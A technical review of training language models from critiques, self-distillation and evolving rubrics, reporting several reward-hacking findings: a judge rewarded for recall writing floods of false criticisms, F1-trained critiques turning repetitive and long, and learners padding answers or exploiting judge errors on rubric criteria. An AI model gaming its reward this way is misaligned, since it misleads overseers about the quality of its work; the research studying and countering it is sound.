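Models check critiques much more reliably when they can compare them with a human critique. On 49 critiques that researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it assessed the critique directly, and 92% of the time when it compared the main points with those in the human critique. The cheaper GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time with direct assessment and 86% with the comparison.

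The most accurate check, at 94%, used Gemini to measure recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model's critique also made. Recall worked well on critiques from a judge that wasn't being trained to maximise it. But when Wang and colleagues used recall as a reward, the judge learned to write a very large number of criticisms, because each extra one might match something the person had said and false ones weren't penalised. The reward rose while the judge's benchmark results got worse.

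The researchers switched to a measure called F1, which also falls when a critique makes points that the human critique doesn't. This worked at first, but in long training runs the judge began to repeat the same criticism, and its responses became extremely long. The reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct choices fell. The researchers then changed the instructions for the model that compares critiques, so that it checks for repeated arguments first.

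Human critiques are expensive, so a reward model was also trained to predict the bonus for comparisons that lacked one. When it stayed fixed, its accuracy declined as the judge's critiques changed. Updating it alongside the judge kept it accurate.

The final 7-billion-parameter judge was more accurate on all seven benchmarks than a copy trained without the critique bonus. On HelpSteer3, for example, its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 71.3% for the copy. Its critiques were also more useful for revision. When Gemini 2.5 Pro edited programs using only the judge's critiques, 87.2% of the programs passed the tests, compared with 82.3% when it used critiques from a judge trained only on its choices.

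### Counting true, missed and invented faults

Suppose a critique names $T$ real faults, misses $M$ and invents $I$. Its precision $P$ is the share of its criticisms that are true, its recall $R$ is the share of real faults it names, and F1 combines the two:

$$P=\frac{T}{T+I},\qquad R=\frac{T}{T+M},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A program might have four real faults, one that deletes the user's files and three that are cosmetic. In the last column, the serious fault counts as five cosmetic ones when calculating recall, and F1 uses this weighted recall.

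| Critique | True | Missed | Invented | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious fault only | 1 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 25% | 40% | 77% |
| Three cosmetic faults | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 55% |
| Serious, one cosmetic, one invented | 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 50% | 57% | 71% |
| All four and 16 invented | 4 | 0 | 16 | 20% | 100% | 33% | 33% |

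A reward for recall alone favours the critique with 20 criticisms. A reward for precision alone gives full marks to any critique without a false claim, even one that makes a single cosmetic complaint. Plain F1 avoids both problems but gives the highest score to the critique that misses the deleted files. Only the version of F1 that includes severity gives the highest score to the critique that names just the serious fault.

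Repetition can make any of these measures misleading if the checker counts remarks instead of distinct faults. Suppose the third critique states the serious fault nine times. It now contains ten true remarks and one false one, so its precision appears to rise from 67% to 91%, although it tells the programmer nothing new.

The methods above cover these requirements to different degrees. DeepSeek's meta-verifier checks precision, while the proof's score accounts for severity and some recall. Wang and colleagues approximate severity by comparing only the main points. CriticGPT's contractors rated critiques for thoroughness and for invented or trivial faults, then gave an overall rating that took both into account.

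The counts are also accurate only if the list of real faults is complete. Suppose a program contains a planted bug and an accidental one that nobody noticed. If a critic reports the accidental bug, an automatic comparison with the list would treat it as invented. The severity weights are also a matter of judgement, and the critic shouldn't set them, because it could call every fault serious.

### Judging research proposals

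For some work, even experts often disagree about which criticisms are right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched another researcher's only 53% of the time. After discussion, preferences that researchers held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time.

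The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, chosen so that one researcher was confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5's agreement was higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

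Some of the models' errors look correctable. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%.

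The human labels have limits too. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models couldn't search the web. More time might have improved both groups' judgements. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. Its labels are also expert opinions, since they come from reviewers' scores for soundness.

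Recordings of the paired discussions show which disagreements a meta-verifier might settle. Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of them to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to a researcher not knowing about earlier work. A meta-verifier could check those claims against the proposal or the literature. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would generalise. Running the experiment could settle many of the disagreements about techniques, but a reward that depended on the result would arrive months after the critique. Another 21% came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count, which no experiment would settle.

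## Turning written feedback into token-level targets

A model can't learn from a critique, even a correct one, until a training procedure turns it into an update. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the model as its own teacher. The model writes an answer and gets feedback, such as an error message. It then rereads the answer with the feedback in view, which changes its next-token probabilities. Training moves the model towards the changed probabilities, so that it can do without the feedback next time.

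### Rereading an answer with the feedback in view

In the paper's example, a user asks Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n. The feedback, "Don't include n," contains no code, but a model that understands it can work out that the expression should have been `range(1, n)`.

Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer and $f$ the feedback. The student is the model without the feedback, and the teacher is the same model with it. The loss adds up the divergence between their predictions at every position in the answer:

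$$\mathcal L_{\text{SDPO}}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\operatorname{stopgrad}\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

The stop-gradient treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Without it, training could also shrink the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback. Reducing this loss is a form of policy gradient in which a possible next token $v$ has the advantage

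$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The table applies this to the position just after `range(1, n`, with made-up probabilities.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `+` | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.25 |
| `)` | 0.04 | 0.88 | 3.09 |

The update makes the plus sign less likely and the closing bracket more likely, although the model never wrote a bracket there. SDPO calculates such advantages for the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position. In the real example, the teacher's and student's predictions were similar for most of the answer and differed at the mistake.

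Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from an error message before its first success. Hübotter and colleagues ran SDPO on individual programming problems that the starting model almost never solved in 64 attempts. SDPO took a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of finding a solution.

### What the feedback contributed

The main experiment used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with runtime errors and failed tests as feedback. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Training used a random half of each problem's tests and the final score used all of them, so the scores measure performance on problems the model had practised, not new ones.

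The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

SDPO gives the learner richer feedback and more precise credit than GRPO does. To separate these two effects, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in it got the same credit. This version still beat GRPO, which shows that the richer feedback helped on its own. Giving credit to one token at each position worked better, and giving credit to 100 candidate tokens at each position worked best.

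They also varied what the teacher saw. A "successful attempt" is one the student itself produced for the same problem, if there was one.

| Shown to the teacher | Teacher's accuracy before training | Teacher's answers with the same error output as the student's | Student's accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error output | 32.5% | 13.7% | 39.9% |
| Successful attempt | 42.4% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
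| Both | 42.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 39.3% | 30.0% | 44.5% |

Error output and a successful attempt complement each other. Adding the original attempt to the teacher's instructions made results worse because the teacher tended to repeat it and the student's answers became less varied.

Between the second and third rows, the teacher's accuracy differs by 0.1 points and the student's by 5.7 points. A teacher's accuracy with the extra information is therefore a poor guide to how much a student can learn from that teacher.

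### A perfect teacher with nothing to pass on

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove in *PAST* that a teacher can succeed every time and still teach nothing. Suppose the task is to write $T$ bits that are all the same. The student picks each bit at random, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, which is 1/4 for three bits and 1/512 for ten. The teacher sees the student's finished attempt and copies its last bit to every position, so the teacher's own answers always pass.

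Now let the student learn from this teacher with $T=3$. After a first bit of 0, its attempt is equally likely to be any of these:

| Student's attempt | Teacher's target for the second bit |
| --- | --- |
| 000 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 |

The student generates the second bit without access to the last one, so the best it can do is match the average target. That average gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, as the student already does. The same is true at every position because the earlier bits contain no information about the last one, so training doesn't change the student.

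Feng and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss in two. If $q_f$ is the teacher's prediction with privileged information $f$, and $\bar q$ is the average of those predictions over everything consistent with what the student can see, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_f\,\|\,\pi)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_f\,\|\,\bar q)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

The student $\pi$ appears only in the last term, so changing the student can't reduce the other term. In the bit task, the last term is zero from the start and the other term is one bit per token. This divergence runs from teacher to student, the opposite of SDPO's direction. Because the task is symmetric, SDPO's direction gives the same result, provided the teacher leaves the other bit a small probability.

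"Don't include n" has a similar weakness, because a request for all numbers from 1 to n doesn't show that this user wants n left out. If as many users want n included, the feedback cancels out and the model doesn't learn which to write. Feedback about a division by zero avoids this problem, because the code fails no matter who asked for it. Feng and colleagues prove that a teacher's advantage carries over when the teacher, on average, favours tokens from which the student itself is more likely to succeed.

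### Leaked solutions and lost alternatives

With real models, a better-informed teacher can leave the student worse than before. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, gave a Qwen3-4B teacher three kinds of help with 725 competition maths problems and counted how many it solved within eight attempts. For each kind of help, they then trained a student on the teacher's predictions and tested the student on AIME 2025 without help.

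| Shown to the teacher | Problems the teacher solved | Student's score on AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 76.4% | 66% |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the largest drop is three problems. But the students also wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when they had not been given one. This is leakage, where the student copies behaviour that makes sense only with the privileged information.

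Du and colleagues looked for its source in the tokens where teacher and student disagreed most. About 3% of tokens accounted for more than half of the disagreement. They let a teacher with an outline of the solution continue from the points of strongest disagreement. Within 16 tokens, they counted 64 signs of a correction, such as "Wait—not necessarily", and 507 references to the hidden outline.

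Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, tracked leakage during training. Their teacher was given a worked solution, while their student, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, was given only the question. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 updates and then fell, while leakage rose throughout the 100 updates. In one answer, the trained model abandoned its own calculation because "the reference solution says" otherwise.

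Their explanation uses the same split of the loss. On average, the updates point towards $\bar q$, which is harmless, but each update also pulls the student towards one particular solution. Early on, the useful part of the update is large and the student improves quickly. Once the student is near $\bar q$, what remains is mostly these pulls towards particular solutions, which may not cancel out over a long run. The network can then start to memorise which solution belongs to which problem.

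Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, found that the privileged information matters most where the student is failing. They cut off attempts by a 1.7-billion-parameter model partway and had the model continue with or without the reference solution. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's advantage is therefore largest on failing attempts, where it depends most on a solution the student won't have.

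Self-distillation can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions, which is called collapse. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the method, cites an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. The model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. One suspected cause is that the teacher, because it is given the answer, assigns low probability to words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then stops writing these words, although they often begin a search for another approach.

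This complicates one of SDPO's apparent successes. On chemistry questions, a model trained with SDPO was more accurate than one trained with GRPO, and its answers were up to 11 times shorter. Hübotter and colleagues attribute the difference to SDPO removing circular reasoning, and their examples support this. But the models were tested on new questions of the same kind as the training questions, and a model has less need to search when answering those.

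### Five repairs

Researchers have tried to keep the dense signal while limiting the damage. Each row of the table gives results from the team that proposed the fix, on that team's own test, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Source | Repair | Learner and test | GRPO | Self-distillation | With the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Keep the teacher near its starting point | Qwen3-8B, programming | 41.2 | 36.1 | 50.6 |
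| Du and colleagues | Give the teacher partial hints | Qwen3-4B, four maths contests | 68.4 | 65.9 | 72.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Train only on correct attempts | Qwen3-8B, three maths contests | 62.9 | 62.8 | 65.8 |
| Feng and colleagues | Train the teacher too | Qwen3-1.7B, three maths contests | 40.5 | 42.8 | 48.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Let the outcome set the direction | Qwen3-VL-8B, five visual reasoning tests | 53.9 | 52.5 | 56.2 |

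The first repair has the largest effect. In SDPO the teacher shares the student's parameters, so without restraint it changes with every update, and training eventually breaks down. Freezing the teacher at its starting parameters produced most of the gain, raising the best score from 36.1% to 48.8%. Letting it follow the student slowly gave 49.3%, and blending it with the starting model gave 50.6%.

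Du and colleagues turn each solution into a chain of checkpoints and show the teacher only those that the student's attempt has reached, plus the next one. If a student working on 5 + 2 × 3 started by adding, the teacher would see "2 × 3 = 6" but not "11". The method also gives less weight to a strong disagreement when the student would find the teacher's next few words either obvious or very surprising. In a separate check, 91% of the most surprising continuations contained leaked information. On three of the contests, partial hints combined with an easy-to-hard order raised the score from 62.2% to 68.9%, and the weighting alone raised it to 67.8%. These scores count problems solved at least once in eight attempts, and by this measure the full method solves about eight more problems out of 120 than plain self-distillation.

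The type of hint also matters. Robert and Qader cite a comparison by Kara and Ersoy in which a critique that rewrote only the student's wrong steps beat a reference solution by 5.27 points. The solution changed the teacher's predictions at every token, including the correct ones. They also cite Yu and colleagues, whose student scored 63.0 when its teacher was given nothing extra, 59.5 when the teacher was given the final answer and 71.3 when the teacher was given step-by-step hints. Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student could work it out for itself in use. The evidence for this rule is still mixed, because the hints came from a stronger model teaching a weaker one, and in Du and colleagues' test a plan did no better than a full solution.

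Hossain and colleagues' method samples eight attempts per problem and trains only on the shortest one with a correct answer. The teacher is usually given another of the student's attempts, often a failed one, so the method needs no written solutions. In their main comparison, ordinary self-distillation improved the model by 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters but only 0.14 at 8 billion, while their method gained more than 3 points at every size. Ordinary self-distillation may have gained so little at 8 billion partly because its training was short. In another comparison, with a longer run, it reached 64.8 at that size, about 2 points above the starting model and 1 point below the new method.

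Feng and colleagues train the teacher to give advice the student can use. On failed attempts, the teacher is rewarded for reaching the right answer and penalized for straying from what the student would write. On correct attempts, it learns not to change the student's predictions. Showing an untrained teacher the student's whole attempt added only 0.6 points to ordinary self-distillation, and training a teacher that couldn't see the attempt added 0.1. Training a teacher that could see it added 5.6. With a 4-billion-parameter student, however, the gain was 0.8 points in a single run.

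Simply adding an outcome reward to self-distillation has had mixed results. Hübotter and colleagues found that mixing GRPO and SDPO advantages helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model and slightly hurt an 8-billion-parameter one. Yang and colleagues' mixture scored 52.9, below GRPO alone. They instead use the teacher only to adjust the size of each token's advantage. Every token in a failed answer still gets a penalty, but tokens the teacher disfavours get a larger one. The teacher can't turn a penalty into a reward, so it can't directly teach the student to write "the reference solution says" in a failed answer.

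With Yang and colleagues' settings, the teacher could change a token's advantage by at most 10%, and its influence fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 updates. A 2.3-point gain over GRPO is surprising for such a small intervention and needs replication. Robert and Qader urge similar caution about the whole field, where most studies are recent and use small Qwen models. Changing the random seed can move a score on a 30-problem contest by as much as 15 points.

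### Training on revisions and critiques

Instead of rescoring the original answer, a model can write a better one with the feedback in view and learn from that. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* tests this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the learner and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the critic. Its first method trains the learner to give its revised answer at the first attempt. Its second adds the loss for predicting the critique. These are scores for first attempts, without any feedback:

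| Training | Logic puzzles | MATH500 | Story writing (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO on single answers | 37.3% | 52.6% | 6.83 |
| GRPO on answers and revisions | 35.2% | 52.3% | 6.41 |
| Learning from revised answers | 80.2% | 54.8% | 8.80 |
| Predicting the critique | 88.0% | 56.7% | 8.40 |

In the second row, the learner saw a critique between its two attempts and earned rewards for both. It got better at using critiques, but on most tasks its first answers barely improved. In another test, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. Learning from revised answers then worked much worse, so the content of the critiques mattered.

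The first method also needs to use the average first attempt as its baseline. If a quarter of first attempts are correct and all revisions are correct, this gives each revision an advantage of 0.75. Comparing the revisions only with each other would give each an advantage of zero, although they are much better than what the learner writes unaided.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* uses critiques to repair ordinary distillation from a larger model. Its 4-billion-parameter teacher often accepted the student's mistakes. On problems it could usually solve, it succeeded 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it continued from late in a student's failed attempt. Yet when asked to list the errors in such attempts, it was right about 73% to 81% of them.

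The method, CriticOPD, therefore has the teacher write a critique first. The student keeps its attempt up to the last error and uses the critique to rewrite the rest. The teacher then scores the rewrite, also using the critique, and the student learns to produce the rewrite without seeing the critique. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 54.7 on six maths tests, compared with 50.1 under ordinary distillation. A 0.6-billion-parameter student averaged 38.9, compared with 34.8.

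The feedback included both a critique and the answer, and the critique mattered far more. Removing the answer lowered the student's score by 0.85 points, while removing only the critique lowered it by 5.90, to below ordinary distillation. A student given only the answer to 5 + 2 × 3 can end on 11 without fixing its method. The critique also improved the teacher's scoring, increasing the average margin between a correction and a continued mistake from 0.24 to 1.47 per token.

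In Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, the critique itself becomes the text that the student learns to write. The students are agents that handle airline and retail customers or shop in a simulated online store. When an agent takes a wrong action, an expert model explains the mistake and supplies the right action. The training example keeps the mistake, adds a message saying that it was wrong, and has the agent write the explanation, the right action or both. In use, the agent gets no such message and simply acts. These are average success rates over four student models and two environments:

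| Training target after a mistake | Success |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 42.8% |
| Right action, with the mistake removed | 51.2% |
| Right action, with the mistake in view | 52.5% |
| Explanation only | 57.4% |
| Explanation and right action | 59.5% |

Explanations alone beat correct actions alone in all eight combinations, although one of them, a small Nemotron model in the online store, accounts for nearly half of the total difference. An explanation can state a rule that applies to many other situations, such as checking a customer's identity before cancelling an order. To write good explanations, the expert needed to see the reference actions and grading criteria. Without them, the average for the three smaller students on the customer-service tasks fell by 7.5 points. But the expert didn't have to be a stronger model. When a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model explained its own mistakes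 using the same information, its success rate rose from 65.1% to 69.4% on the customer-service tasks and from 53.1% to 61.0% in the online store.

Zeng and colleagues also trained the smaller students to copy the expert's successful runs. In the store, their scores fell to between 15% and 19% because they kept searching for items until they ran out of turns. Students trained on explanations and right actions scored between 59% and 65%. With customers, two of the three students did better copying the expert than learning from explanations, and did best with an equal mix of both kinds of data.

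## Rubrics rewritten as the learner changes

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, such as advising a patient or surveying a field of research. A developer can ask an AI judge for one overall mark, but the learner may then learn the judge's tastes. A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria, and the judge decides whether an answer meets each one. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the judge gives answer $y$ a mark of $s_k(y)$ between 0 and 1, the reward is

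$$S(y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k(y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k}$$

A criterion with a negative weight is a penalty. An answer that meets all the positive criteria and incurs no penalty gets 1.

### Three criteria, one of them useful

Suppose a user asks why 5 + 2 × 3 isn't 21, and the learner writes four answers. The rubric has three criteria of equal weight.

| Criterion | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Standard deviation |
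| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the result as 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Says that multiplication comes first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Shows how brackets would change the result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

GRPO gives the first answer an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58, the same as if the second criterion were the only one. The first and third criteria don't affect the update because the learner already meets the first every time and never meets the third.

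After some training, the learner may state in all four answers that multiplication comes first. Every answer then gets a reward of 0.67, so the reward variance is zero and the learner gains nothing more from the rubric. The answers may still differ in ways the rubric doesn't cover. For example, an answer with three added paragraphs of padding gets the same reward as the rest.

### How DR Tulu changes its criteria

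Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, rewrote the rubric throughout training. Their learner is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes long answers with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question and drafts criteria that stay in place permanently. Each training step can add more:

1. The learner writes several answers to a question.
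2. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the searches behind them and the current rubric, then drafts criteria for differences that the rubric misses.
3. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, marks every answer on every criterion, and a variant of GRPO updates the learner.
4. The system deletes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same mark. It ranks the others by standard deviation and keeps a fixed number from the top.

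GPT-4.1 is instructed to write one to five new criteria, or none if the rubric already covers the differences. Because its input includes the learner's search results, it can write criteria that require particular facts. About 52% of the added criteria stated a specific fact, compared with 22% of criteria that a model wrote without searching. "Discusses benchmarks" is easier to satisfy with a vague or invented remark than "mentions benchmarks A and B".

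Ranking criteria by standard deviation favours those that separate the answers, whether or not the criteria are important. With eight answers, a trivial feature found in four of them has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a dangerous error found in only one has 0.33. The permanent criteria are exempt from deletion, so a designer can protect essential requirements by making them permanent.

Some of the new criteria penalise gaming. For example, a learner can raise its citation score by copying retrieved passages word for word, and GPT-4.1 can add a criterion against that. Shao and colleagues demonstrated the idea by training on a single request for a survey article. The initial rubric required only that the article mention the first paper on its subject. Some answers contained Python code, a known habit of the Qwen model they started from. The evolving rubric penalised irrelevant code, which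 became less common than under the fixed rubric. New criteria can therefore reduce an unforeseen fault, though a leftover habit is probably easier to spot than a new form of gaming.

The penalty also has to be added before every answer uses the same trick, because penalizing all of them equally doesn't change any advantage. Once no answer uses the trick, the penalty no longer separates the answers and the system deletes it, so GPT-4.1 would have to detect the trick again if it came back.

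### What the changing criteria added

The table shows results on four tests of long, researched answers. ScholarQA, which covers scientific literature, also scores citations.

| System | ScholarQA | Average of the other three | Average of all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 57.2 | 23.5 | 31.9 |
| The same, after imitating GPT-5 | 72.3 | 48.5 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu, after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 58.0 | 65.6 |
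| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 46.5 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 60.0 | 64.9 |

DR Tulu beat Tongyi, the best earlier open model, by 15.6 points overall. However, Tongyi doesn't write citations, and the lead shrinks to 6.8 points when ScholarQA is excluded. DR Tulu roughly matched the OpenAI system of the time at about a thousandth of the cost per question.

Only a small part of DR Tulu's improvement came from changing the rubric. Reinforcement learning added 11.7 points to the average score. In a separate comparison over 2,500 updates, removing the evolving criteria and keeping the initial ones lowered scores by up to 2 points, though the gap was still widening.

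The content of the initial criteria mattered too. Starting from a model that averaged 54.7, 500 updates with one general rubric for all questions brought the average to 54.8. Criteria written for each question without searching brought it to 55.6, and criteria based on searches brought it to 56.7. The general rubric raised the ScholarQA score by 7.2 points but lowered scores on the other three tests.

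A strong judge was less important. The average after 1,000 updates was 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both wrote and applied the criteria, and 59.6 with the GPT models.

### Comparing the learner with an earlier version

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with rubrics written by people. At each update, o3-mini compares eight answers from the current learner with eight from a control model and turns the differences into about eight extra criteria. The control is either the starting model or the learner from the previous step. Unlike DR Tulu, which keeps useful criteria for later, this method drafts new ones each time.

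In their example of a gap, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer usefully adds that the test is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. Both answers get full marks under the fixed rubric, but comparing them can turn the difference into a new criterion.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can distort the update:

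$$\|g_U-g_R\|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the policy gradient under the complete rubric, $g_R$ is the gradient under the existing one, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit. The proof assumes that the added criteria belong in the complete rubric, so it does not apply to a criterion that rewards something irrelevant.

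Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with several rewards. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. The GPQA results come from separate training runs on expert questions.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| One overall mark from an AI judge | 42.2 | 26.9 | 34.5 |
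| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 36.6 |
| The same, plus criteria drafted from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous learner | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

Drafting criteria by comparing pairs of answers worked better than drafting them from single answers, which supports the use of contrast. But answer length explains much of the improvement on AlpacaEval. The human-written rubric raised the raw score by 16.4 points and left the length-corrected score almost unchanged. Adding criteria from the comparisons raised the raw score by another 8.6 points and the length-corrected score by 2.4, barely beating the fixed general criteria on the latter. Using the starting model as the control gave a somewhat better length-corrected score of 31.5.

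### Telling excellent answers from good ones

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies which reward errors do the most harm by the end of training. It assumes the same drift penalty $\beta$ as DPO, so the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 148 times as large for an answer with a reward of 1 as for one with a reward of 0.5, so nearly all the final policy's answers come from the top of the scale.

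Suppose the starting model's answers are spread evenly in true quality from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.50. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, training on the correct reward raises the average to 0.90. A reward that ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse also raises it to 0.90, but one that ranks the better half in reverse raises it to only 0.60.

They therefore refine each rubric before training, using answers from stronger models. GPT-4.1 compares the two answers that score highest under the current rubric, adds or sharpens criteria to tell them apart, and then repeats the process. In a medical example, two excellent answers tied until a new criterion required saying that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

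Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on medical questions with the initial rubrics, beat the finished Qwen3-8B model 21.7% of the time. Refining the rubrics on one pair of good answers raised this to 22.4%, on one pair of better answers to 26.5%, and on four varied pairs of excellent answers to 34.4%. In longer runs, performance under the initial rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly, while the most refined rubrics delayed the decline. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, but scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from medical experts.

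The refined rubrics still missed many differences between strong answers. On pairs of such answers, the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences rose from 40% to between 48% and 49%, with ties counted as errors.

The theorem describes the end result of training, not how quickly training reaches it. A criterion that separates two excellent answers gives no signal to a learner whose answers all fail it. Criteria drafted from the learner's own answers are more likely to help early on, and those drafted from excellent answers may matter more later.

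### Whether detailed criteria invite gaming

A learner can game a rubric by exploiting the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by having a panel of three stronger models mark the same answers against the same fixed rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the share of criteria it newly marked as met that all three panel models marked as unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

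In 36% of the false credits, the answer met only part of a compound criterion, so splitting such criteria into separate ones should make them harder to game. In most of the others, the judge credited something the answer only implied or accepted a related point in place of the right one.

The more accurate judge didn't fix the omissions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the criteria mostly reward including particular content, which encourages the learner to make more claims.

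A rubric that lists many things to mention can encourage padding. But making the rubric vague isn't a remedy, since in DR Tulu, criteria specific to each question worked better than a single general rubric. These comparisons also changed what the criteria covered, so none of them isolates the effect of detail.

Newer work tries to limit gaming at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial testing to repair faulty criteria before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each update, so the rubric keeps changing during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to detect when the learner starts to exploit them.

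### Training on a moving target

When the rubric changes, the same answer can score 0.8 at one point in training and 0.6 later. GRPO still works because it compares only answers to the same question, marked with the same criteria. In DR Tulu, the benefit of evolving criteria grew over 2,500 updates, which is some evidence that the changes didn't destabilise training. Its permanent criteria may have helped keep it stable.

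A changing rubric makes the reward a poor measure of progress, since harder criteria can hide improvement. The reward can mislead even when the rubric is fixed. Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training reward weren't always the best on outside tests, perhaps because the learner had adapted to the training judge.

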